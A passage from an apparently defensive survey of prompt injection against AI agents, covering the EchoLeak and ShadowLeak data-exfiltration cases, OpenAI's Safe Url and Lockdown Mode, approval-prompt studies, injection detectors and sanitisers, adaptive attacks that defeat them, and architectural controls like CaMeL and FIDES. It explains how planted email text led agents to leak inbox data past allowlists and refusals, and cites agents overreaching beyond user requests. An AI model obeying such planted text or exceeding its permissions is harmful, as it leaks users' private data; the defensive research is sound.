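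Microsoft already had several defences. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but the email read like a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser blocked images from domains that were not on an approved list, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data went to Microsoft's server and from there to the attacker's. No control checked the request's final destination or what its address contained.

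Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips incoming outside content of embedded images and the type of link the filter had missed. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle, but this refers to a demonstration against a commercial product. GCVE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none".

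### ShadowLeak

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature reads sources and writes a report, and users can connect it to Gmail so that it also reads their mail. In *ShadowLeak*, the security firm Radware describes sending an email that led the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and send them to a server the firm had chosen. Radware expects the same method to work with other connected sources, such as Google Drive or Outlook, where it could expose contracts, meeting notes or customer records.

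OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on those that Deep Research's browsing tool could open. The model often treated the request as suspicious, and some attempts failed, but it refused inconsistently and Radware eventually got past the refusals.

Radware's published example is the restructuring email that OpenAI later reprinted. Radware reports a 100 percent success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran, while OpenAI reports 50 percent. The two companies may have tested different versions of the email or the product.

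Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August, without telling Radware at the time, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware had not seen anyone exploit it, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Embrace The Red dates an improvement in OpenAI's address checks to about the time of the fix, and those checks now cover Deep Research.

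The two attacks differ in where the outgoing request starts. In EchoLeak it starts in the employee's own program, so it crosses the employer's network, though it looks like ordinary traffic to Microsoft. In ShadowLeak it starts on OpenAI's servers and never crosses the employer's network, so the employer's web gateway, monitoring software and browser settings could not inspect or block it, nor could an egress proxy around the employee's computer. Only the provider can block such a request. Customers can choose which mailboxes and files to connect and use any activity records the provider offers.

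### OpenAI's check on web addresses

OpenAI considered allowing agents to open links only on well-known websites, but gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Many legitimate sites support redirects, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, because people visit many sites besides the popular ones, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

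Willison collected cases that show other ways a trusted list can fail. The email product Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, a domain where strangers can create forms that collect data. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers registered it themselves.

OpenAI decided to check the complete address instead of the site's reputation. The safeguard, which it calls Safe Url, works as follows:

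1. A web crawler builds an index of public addresses, as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for the same address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent may load it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user before anything opens. The warning explains that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

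An address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If a model adds a line from the user's inbox to a public address, the result is a new address that won't match any in the crawler's index. The check works even when the attacker's website is in the index, and nobody has to judge whether the site is honest. But harmless addresses also fail the check if the crawler hasn't seen them, such as those of very new pages or private shared documents.

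OpenAI says that most attempts to make ChatGPT send out secrets fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is meant for the attempts it doesn't refuse. Safe Url also covers searches in Deep Research and navigation in OpenAI's browser, Atlas. Small applications that ChatGPT creates or runs have a separate sandbox, which detects unexpected communication and asks for the user's consent.

Anthropic uses a related rule for the tool with which Claude fetches web pages. Willison explains that Claude may fetch only addresses that the user has entered or its search tool has returned, not ones it constructs itself. The original rule also allowed links on pages that Claude had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception. The rule needs no index of the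 web, but it depends on knowing which text came from the user. Willison notes that developers who build on Claude often paste untrusted content into what the software treats as the user's message, which allows Claude to fetch addresses in that content.

OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. It does not promise that a page is accurate or free of harmful instructions, or that the site won't try to deceive the user. Embrace The Red calls the safeguard a significant improvement but finds that small leaks remain possible. It also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or apply it. OpenAI has applied safeguards unevenly before. Its apps for Mac and iPhone once lacked the early version of the check, and in ShadowLeak the browsing tool lacked limits that already applied to images.

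### Turning features off

A simpler approach is to remove the feature that makes the request. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, so the image leak in EchoLeak does not affect it. Gemini also removes links flagged as suspicious by Google's Safe Browsing service. Blocking images is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad address.

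Developers whose agents post in Slack can switch off previews for each message, using one setting for links and another for media. Many agents need neither kind of preview, and users can still choose to open a link. Clicking a link can also leak data, so links still need checking.

OpenAI offers a much broader restriction called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads, images from the web and network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor. OpenAI intends it for people with unusually high security needs, such as executives, and says most users don't need it.

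The mode covers less than its name may suggest. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, or affect Codex's network access. Planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. In workspaces managed by an organisation, connected apps can stay on, and administrators must choose which apps and actions to permit. Users of personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents every leak.

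These restrictions suit someone who mainly wants answers about confidential documents. An email assistant has to send messages, so it can't block every way for data to leave. Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent where it can't sufficiently detect or block a harm by other means. In Outlook, for example, Copilot drafts an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

### What an approval prompt should show

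Most approval prompts describe only the next step, which often isn't enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a careful user could easily approve the request.

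Their alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction word for word. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record instead of the agent's description. It then states the combined effect in one place: the attachment was built from the raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement. If the details of the action change after approval, the software checks them again.

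Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
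| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence that organising it differently also helps is weaker. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

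Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse in ordinary use, where attacks are rare and the user is focused on another task. In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues let the software behind the prompt block actions by itself. For one agent, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. Where software can recognise violations that reliably, it seems better to block them than to ask the user.

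The same principles apply to leaks through web addresses. Safe Url's confirmation shows the user the information that would be sent. This is much more useful than just asking whether to open a link, because few people can tell what a long address contains.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts also have to be rare enough that people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the software approved actions automatically, for instance because users had turned on a mode that skips all prompts. Some had done so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. The reports suggest that excessive prompting leads some users to stop reviewing actions altogether,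 but they can't show how often approval works, because nobody files a report when a user correctly refuses an action.

One possible remedy is to let users set permissions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements with 113 people who had no professional software background. Some were asked to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. All supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested.

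The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under these rules, participants had approved 133 when asked.

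In Yan's study, the group with fewer prompts approved more of what it should have refused, which is hard to explain by approval fatigue alone. Perhaps people who had already written rules felt protected by them, but the arrangements differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause. The overreach also came from the simulated agent, not from an attacker. Still, showing fewer prompts is not enough if the remaining ones don't help people notice what is wrong.

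The timing of user checks may also matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. This preference doesn't show that intermediate checks are more accurate, but an early check gives the user a chance to stop a mistake before later steps build on it.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

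OpenAI ranks the actions of connected apps by risk for administrators who use Lockdown Mode, and the ranking is also a reasonable guide to which actions are worth interrupting a user to approve. Reading from a trusted app carries a lower risk of leaking data, although it can give an attacker something to steal. Writing is riskier, and the risk depends mainly on who can see the result. A note visible only to trusted colleagues is a medium risk. OpenAI advises against enabling write actions whose effects an attacker might see, and against enabling any action in an untrusted app.

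Another reason to ask the user for confirmation is that the harm would be hard to undo. Google requires confirmation for some risky operations, such as deleting calendar events, and its example lists the events that would be deleted. Loading an address that is already in a public index hardly needs a prompt, and asking would use up attention the user needs for other decisions.

For the email assistant, this suggests asking before it deletes mail or writes to someone new. A message to a familiar recipient can still be unsafe, as the auditor example shows, so whenever the assistant attaches a file or includes material from other messages, it should show the user where that material came from before sending it.

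## Screening incoming content for hidden instructions

Screening checks, cleans or marks each email, web page and tool result before the model acts on it, whereas an approval prompt appears only after the model has read a stranger's text and chosen an action. Several screening methods appeared nearly perfect in their original tests, but two studies in 2025 showed that the attacks in those tests had been too easy to block.

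### Checking the format

A schema is a fixed list of the fields a tool may return and the type of value each one holds. Suppose the email assistant asks a calendar tool when the user is free. The schema could require a list of start and end times and nothing else. If the result contains an extra field, or a sentence where a time should be, the software rejects it before the model sees it. This check takes little compute, and an attacker can't get around it by rewording the hidden instructions.

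Schema validation does little for fields that have to hold free text. A meeting title or the body of an email can contain any sentence and still match the schema. Converting messages into fixed fields reduces free text, but the rest still needs screening. The schema helps with this by splitting a result into pieces that a filter can examine separately. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that their filter sometimes broke the format of a tool result when it processed the whole result at once. Their software therefore takes the result apart, filters every field name and value, and puts it back together.

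Software can also remove text that a person would never see, such as white letters on a white page. This is worth doing, but it misses most of the disguises researchers have studied. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the attacks in 27 of 37 papers concealed the planted text. Three of the 27 papers used visual hiding, three used encoding, and the other 21 either buried the text in surrounding material or used an optimised string that looks meaningless to a person.

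### The methods of 2024

Spotlighting marks untrusted content with special delimiters and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both add almost no overhead and work with any model. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) cites first results for spotlighting in which attack success fell from over 50 percent to under 2 percent.

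Later tests had less favorable results. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, while some of the content it reads contains planted instructions. When Wang, Chen and colleagues ran one of the benchmark's stronger standard attacks on GPT-4o, spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate only from 42 to 32 percent. Sandwiching reduced it to 22 percent, and the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks than it did without the defense.

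Another approach is to train the model itself to treat the two kinds of text differently. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, examined three such methods:

- The instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules take priority over a command in a web page. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini.
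- StruQ puts the request and the data in separate sections, divided by special tokens that the software deletes from incoming data. Training examples with planted instructions then teach the model to answer only the request.
- SecAlign gives the model a good and a bad response to each contaminated example and trains it to prefer the good one.

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign relied mainly on a single planted command to print a particular word. Jia and colleagues used 4,900 attack cases drawn from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and another 1,000 drawn from multiple-choice exam questions. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on its intended task and, separately, on the attacker's task. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the language tasks and the second is for the exam questions.

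| Model | Proper work, no attack | Attacker's task, standard attack | Attacker's task, optimised attack | Attacker's task, attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The same model with StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The same model with SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |
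| GPT-4o mini, instruction hierarchy | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.75 | not tested | not tested |

StruQ and SecAlign blocked most standard attacks, but both made the model noticeably worse at its tasks. They failed mainly against optimised attacks, in which a program adjusts the planted text using the model's internals. These attacks only work if the attacker can download the model's weights, and Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 and 25 cases. The GPT-4o mini result is also worrying, because a standard attack was enough. But nobody can tell from these figures how much the hierarchy training helped, because there is no version of the model without it for comparison.

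*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that a model trained on a limited set of handwritten attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much broader range of attacks and scenarios, and found that its resistance generalised better.

### Detectors

A detector classifies each piece of incoming content as clean or contaminated, without changing the agent's model. Meta's PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are small language models trained on a mixture of ordinary text and known attacks. Because they are small, they can check everything an agent reads quickly and with little compute.

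Other detectors look for the effect of an attack instead of its wording. DataSentinel asks a test model to repeat a secret code, gives it the content, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat the code. Attention Tracker looks inside the model for signs that its attention has moved from the user's instruction to the content. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If both runs produce the same tool call, the content probably caused it.

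PromptArmor, an academic method that shares its name with the security vendor, prompts a general-purpose language model to check whether a piece of content contains a planted instruction and, if so, to quote it (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The software then finds the quoted words and deletes them, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. Accuracy depends heavily on the model. On AgentDojo, the version with GPT-3.5 flagged 11 percent of clean tool results and missed 16 percent of contaminated ones, while the versions with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini kept both rates below 1 percent.

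Published scores for detectors can be misleading. Researchers often report the AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks contaminated text above clean text. In use, a detector also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and it can rank text well but have a poor threshold. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks but flagged 89 percent of clean samples. Attention Tracker had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the exam questions but missed 69 percent of attacks. When they adapted the attack to Attention Tracker, the strongest versions evaded it at least 96 percent of the time on both sets.

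### Ten hostile documents in ten thousand

Even a small false-positive rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, of which 10 are hostile. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 misses 0.13 percent of contaminated content and wrongly flags 0.56 percent of clean content. It should therefore catch 10 × 0.9987, or practically all 10, and raise 9,990 × 0.0056 ≈ 56 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

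10 × 0.9987 ÷ (10 × 0.9987 + 9,990 × 0.0056) ≈ 15 percent.

About 17 of every 20 alarms are therefore false, even though the detector is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other rates that Shi and colleagues measured.

| Detector | Hostile documents caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 clean documents | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
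| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 10 | 7 | 59% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 10 | 56 | 15% |
| DataSentinel | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| Protect AI's detector | 8 | 2,838 | 0.3% |

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of messages screened in a task. If the email assistant summarises 20 clean messages and mistakes are independent, the GPT-4.1 version has an 11 percent chance of flagging at least one, and Protect AI's detector would almost always do so.

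These rates come from simulated tool results and standard attacks. A real mailbox contains contracts, newsletters and automated notices, many of them full of commands, so anyone installing a detector should first measure its false-positive rate on their own mail. The catch rates are even less likely to carry over, because the test attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

### Removing the instruction and keeping the rest

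A sanitiser deletes suspicious text and passes on the rest, so when it wrongly flags harmless text, the agent loses a sentence or two instead of the whole document. PromptArmor deletes the passages it quotes as suspicious. CommandSans and DataFilter use models trained to sanitise content.

CommandSans labels each token in a tool result by whether it belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system, then deletes those that do. It doesn't judge whether the instruction is malicious, on the reasoning that data should not contain commands for the agent, while instructions to people ("please pay by Friday") are a normal part of email and should stay. Because the model doesn't have to recognize malice, Das and colleagues could train it on ordinary instruction datasets instead of realistic attacks, which are hard to collect. They had GPT-4 mark the AI-directed instructions in 4,000 examples and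 trained a small model to reproduce the marks. They also trained a second version that included synthetic attacks.

On AgentDojo, the second version cut attack success against GPT-4o from 34.7 to 3.5 percent without reducing the number of tasks completed. The extra attack examples did not help on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides varied instructions in realistic text, where the first version cut attack success from 57 to 14 percent and the second only to 27 percent. Neither version helped much with questions about code, where CommandSans removed the instruction but left the malicious code next to it.

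Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent that CommandSans protected. The experts could read its source code, see which words it had deleted and adjust their attempts. Attack success was 34 percent without the sanitiser and 3 percent with it. Most successful attacks exploited how the model splits words into tokens, a weakness that retraining fixed. One of 360 submissions worked by rephrasing the command so it no longer looked like an instruction to an AI, which Das and colleagues accept as a limitation.

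DataFilter, a model with 8 billion parameters, also reads the user's request when it writes out a clean copy of the incoming data. The request matters because some commands belong in the data, such as the items in an emailed to-do list that the user wants summarised. In an early experiment without the request, the filter stopped every attack on AgentDojo by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including the useful ones. The finished version held the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks to 1.2 percent or less and lowered the task completion rate by two percentage points. Because the filter writes new text, it can add content that was not in the original. Early versions tended to complete a passage after removing an instruction from it, and Wang, Chen and colleagues had to train the model not to.

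Any sanitiser will have difficulty with some legitimate tasks. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent to follow the setup instructions in a project's files, and the agent should obey them. Wang and colleagues' survey found that 34 of 41 published defences could not support tasks like this, in which the user lets outside content determine the next step. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that CommandSans may also mistake legal and financial language for instructions, since words like "shall" are routine there, but nobody has tested this.

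Other attacks contain no instruction for screening to remove. If a supplier's email gives a false account number, the assistant can pay the wrong person while following its user's request exactly. The survey tested eight defences, including four that operated on the text, against attacks that changed a value or distorted a calculation. None of them was much better than having no defence.

### The attacker moves second

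Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, often older than the defence being tested, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who had that advantage. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful material.

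Their automated attacks all repeated the same loop. Each attack proposed a text, observed how the defended system responded, then kept and revised the most promising attempts. In one version, a language model revised the texts, with up to 800 tries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. When attacking detectors, the model also received the detector's confidence score. Another version trained the attacking model through reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

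Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. StruQ failed in every case. Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, failed in 96 percent of cases, although its reported failure rate against AgentDojo's fixed attacks was 2 percent. The table gives the results for defences that work with any model.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of a fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of the adaptive attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Success of the adaptive attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
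|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard was the most robust defence, but it roughly halved the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed. MELON and PIGuard both stopped every fixed attack, so both would have scored perfectly on a conventional test. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed even with no defence, so it could not have shown whether a defence worked.

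The detectors failed because the successful texts didn't look hostile. Many presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in the user's task. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of ordinary correspondence.

In the 29 scenarios that both human participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one participant succeeded in every one. Individual submissions succeeded much less often. Against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, 0 to 2.4 percent worked, with or without a defence. On some other models the rate was higher with the defence on, but the participants and their effort varied too much to conclude that the defence did harm.

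DataFilter appeared around the same time, and its inventors, Wang, Chen and colleagues, tested it with the same kind of automated search. The search succeeded 83 percent of the time against DataFilter and 93 percent against PromptArmor. Adaptive attacks that the inventors had written by hand succeeded against DataFilter at most 1 percent of the time, so a defence's inventors may not be the best people to devise attacks on it.

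Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a powerful attacker. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see the detector's confidence score, or even whether the attack worked. But an attacker could practise on their own copy of a commercial product, and the search didn't need many tries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before the first success was 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The study also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Its results are therefore little evidence about how well controls outside the model work.

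### What screening is still good for

Nasr and colleagues still call detectors "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy", because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. Narisetty and colleagues also see value in screening as one layer among several, but stress that it can't guarantee anything. This seems right, since someone who sends the same planted text to thousands of mailboxes is unlikely to tune it for each one. Screening is also cheap and fast, with DataFilter adding less than $0.0005 and about half a second to a typical task.

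Models themselves have also become better at resisting attacks. The adaptive search succeeded every time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 75 percent of the time against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, and the low attack rates against Anthropic's later Opus 5 also suggest improvement. Better training probably accounts for much of this, so the idea behind the instruction hierarchy has held up better than its first version. The improvement also makes some separate detectors less useful, because a detector that blocks only crude attacks still raises false alarms but adds little to a model that already ignores those attacks.

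Tests of detectors in 2026 have mostly confirmed this. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of relying on a fixed set. On its GitHub tasks with GPT-4o mini, PIGuard reduced these attacks' success rate from 43 to 12 percent, while spotlighting didn't help. But much of PIGuard's security seems to come from preventing the agent from working. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 65 to 30 percent on the GitHub tasks and from 40 to 5 percent on everyday tasks.

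*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, the strongest defences against fixed attacks, let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40 that were known to be vulnerable. The paper still offers a useful explanation, which is that existing defences judge each piece of content by itself and don't check whether the agent's behaviour still serves the user's task.

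Another 2026 study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, suggests checking outgoing responses. It ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups to see whether models would reveal secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each response before delivery, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Leaking a secret in a response is a much narrower problem than misusing a tool, so this doesn't show that output checks can replace other controls. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in general against directly comparing the results of defences that work at different layers.

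### Where to put a screen

The natural place for the screen is between the tools and the model, so that every tool result passes through it before entering the model's context. Screening only what the user types would miss indirect prompt injection. For the email assistant, the screen should cover message bodies, attachments, linked pages and notes recalled from memory. Format checks should run first because they take little compute and reject some content outright. A sanitiser or detector can then examine the remaining free text.

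Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can also inject instructions into the model that screens for injections. Das and colleagues therefore chose a small model that labels tokens and can't follow instructions. PromptArmor and DataFilter use models that can follow instructions, which leaves them open to this attack but gives them a better understanding of the text. Such a screen should have no tools, so that an attacker who takes it over can corrupt its output but can't send anything. DataFilter also needs a short version of the user's request, and it performs poorly when developers pass it a long prompt full of tool descriptions and policies.

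### What to do when it raises an alarm

The simplest response to flagged content is to drop it or stop the task. When Das and colleagues tested GPT-4o without any attacks, a detector that stopped the agent at every alarm cut the share of tasks completed from 69 to 7 percent. Dropping content also gives outsiders a way to interfere, since anyone who can add a suspicious sentence to a shared email thread may be able to make the assistant ignore the thread.

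Stripping the suspicious passage is usually better. With PromptArmor and o4-mini removing planted text, agents under attack completed 76 percent of their tasks, compared with 64 percent for undefended agents. The software should keep what it removed and tell the user that something is missing, because the user can't tell from a summary that a paragraph was removed. However, the sanitiser may remove only part of an attack, and the agent may then treat the rest as safe.

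Asking the user has the same weaknesses as any other approval prompt, and false alarms make them worse. At the rates calculated for PromptArmor with GPT-4.1, 56 of 66 alarms would be false.

The agent can also continue with fewer permissions. This is a milder version of David C's rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote what it reads. Narisetty and colleagues find the same idea in Biba's integrity model, an older computer security rule. After an alarm, the email assistant could still summarise the message, but it would need the user's approval to send mail, open links or change stored preferences in that session. A false alarm would then mean a confirmation or two for the user instead of a lost message.

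For the email assistant, the best default is probably to remove the flagged passage and reduce permissions, since each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. Passing the screen should not give a message extra permissions, because an attacker who has tested a text against the screen will send only a version that passes.

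## Enforcing rules on tool calls outside the model

When a hostile message gets past the screen, the damage depends on what the agent can do next. Several research groups therefore assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and let ordinary software decide which actions run. A planted instruction may still lead the model to propose forwarding the whole inbox, but no email is sent until the software carries out the tool call.

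A reference monitor is software outside the model that checks actions against a fixed policy before allowing them to run. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 US Air Force study. The monitor must check every action (complete mediation), be protected from tampering by the programs it restricts, and be small enough for people to verify. Two other ideas from the 1970s help with writing the policy. Under least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task needs. In Biba's integrity model, a program that reads untrustworthy data is treated as untrustworthy itself and may no longer change anything more trustworthy than that data.

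An egress proxy is a reference monitor for network connections, but it can often inspect little more than a server's name. A monitor for tool calls can inspect more, because each call names a tool and its arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) write in *Progent* that everything an agent does to the outside world passes through such a call. Deciding which calls to allow is the hard part, because the same call, such as emailing a report to Anna, may be what the user wants in one task and data theft in another.

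### Keeping the planner away from strangers' text

One approach is to choose the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted input. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, all of which prevent the agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

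The strictest design, the action selector, turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never shows the model the result. That is enough for a customer-service bot that sends people a link to their last order. Plan-then-execute is looser, because the model can plan a series of calls before the software runs them. If the user asks for today's schedule to go to their boss, the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, and the software runs exactly those. Planted text in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the content of the email.

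Other designs limit how much untrusted text can influence the agent. For example, an agent looking for this month's invoices can give each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no, so a malicious file can do little more than be mistaken for an invoice. After turning the user's prompt into a database query, an agent can also delete the prompt from its context in case the user pasted in malicious text.

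*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the most influential design, the dual-model pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans and calls tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software sits between them and stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables. For example, the privileged model can have the quarantined model extract an email address from a message. The software stores the address in a variable called ADDRESS and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then writes a call that sends mail to ADDRESS, and the software fills in the real address only when it makes the call.

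The dual-model pattern protects the choice of action but not the contents of the variable. If the message contains an attacker's address, the assistant will follow its plan and send mail there. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies two later systems, CaMeL and FIDES, as implementations of this pattern, and both add checks on the data.

### CaMeL runs the plan as a program

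In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a stripped-down version of Python. According to TechSpot, the program might contain a line that fetches the latest email, but the model doesn't receive the email. A secure interpreter then runs the program. Every value passes through the interpreter, so it can record each value's source and permitted readers in what CaMeL calls a capability. When a value reaches a sensitive tool, the interpreter checks its capability and can block the call or ask the user.

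Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" against prompt injection in two and a half years and that CaMeL was finally an exception. Narisetty and colleagues cite its results on the AgentDojo benchmark, where it completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

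The average loss of seven percentage points is modest, but *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Developers also have to rebuild an agent around CaMeL's interpreter, which is a lot of work for a company that already has a working product.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

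CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, which means labelling data by trust and secrecy, keeping the labels attached as the data moves, and blocking actions that break the rules for those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules most clearly, for a Microsoft system called FIDES.

Each piece of data has two labels. The trust label is either trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. The secrecy label can be as simple as public or secret, but a list of the people allowed to read the data is more useful. When the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label of each type:

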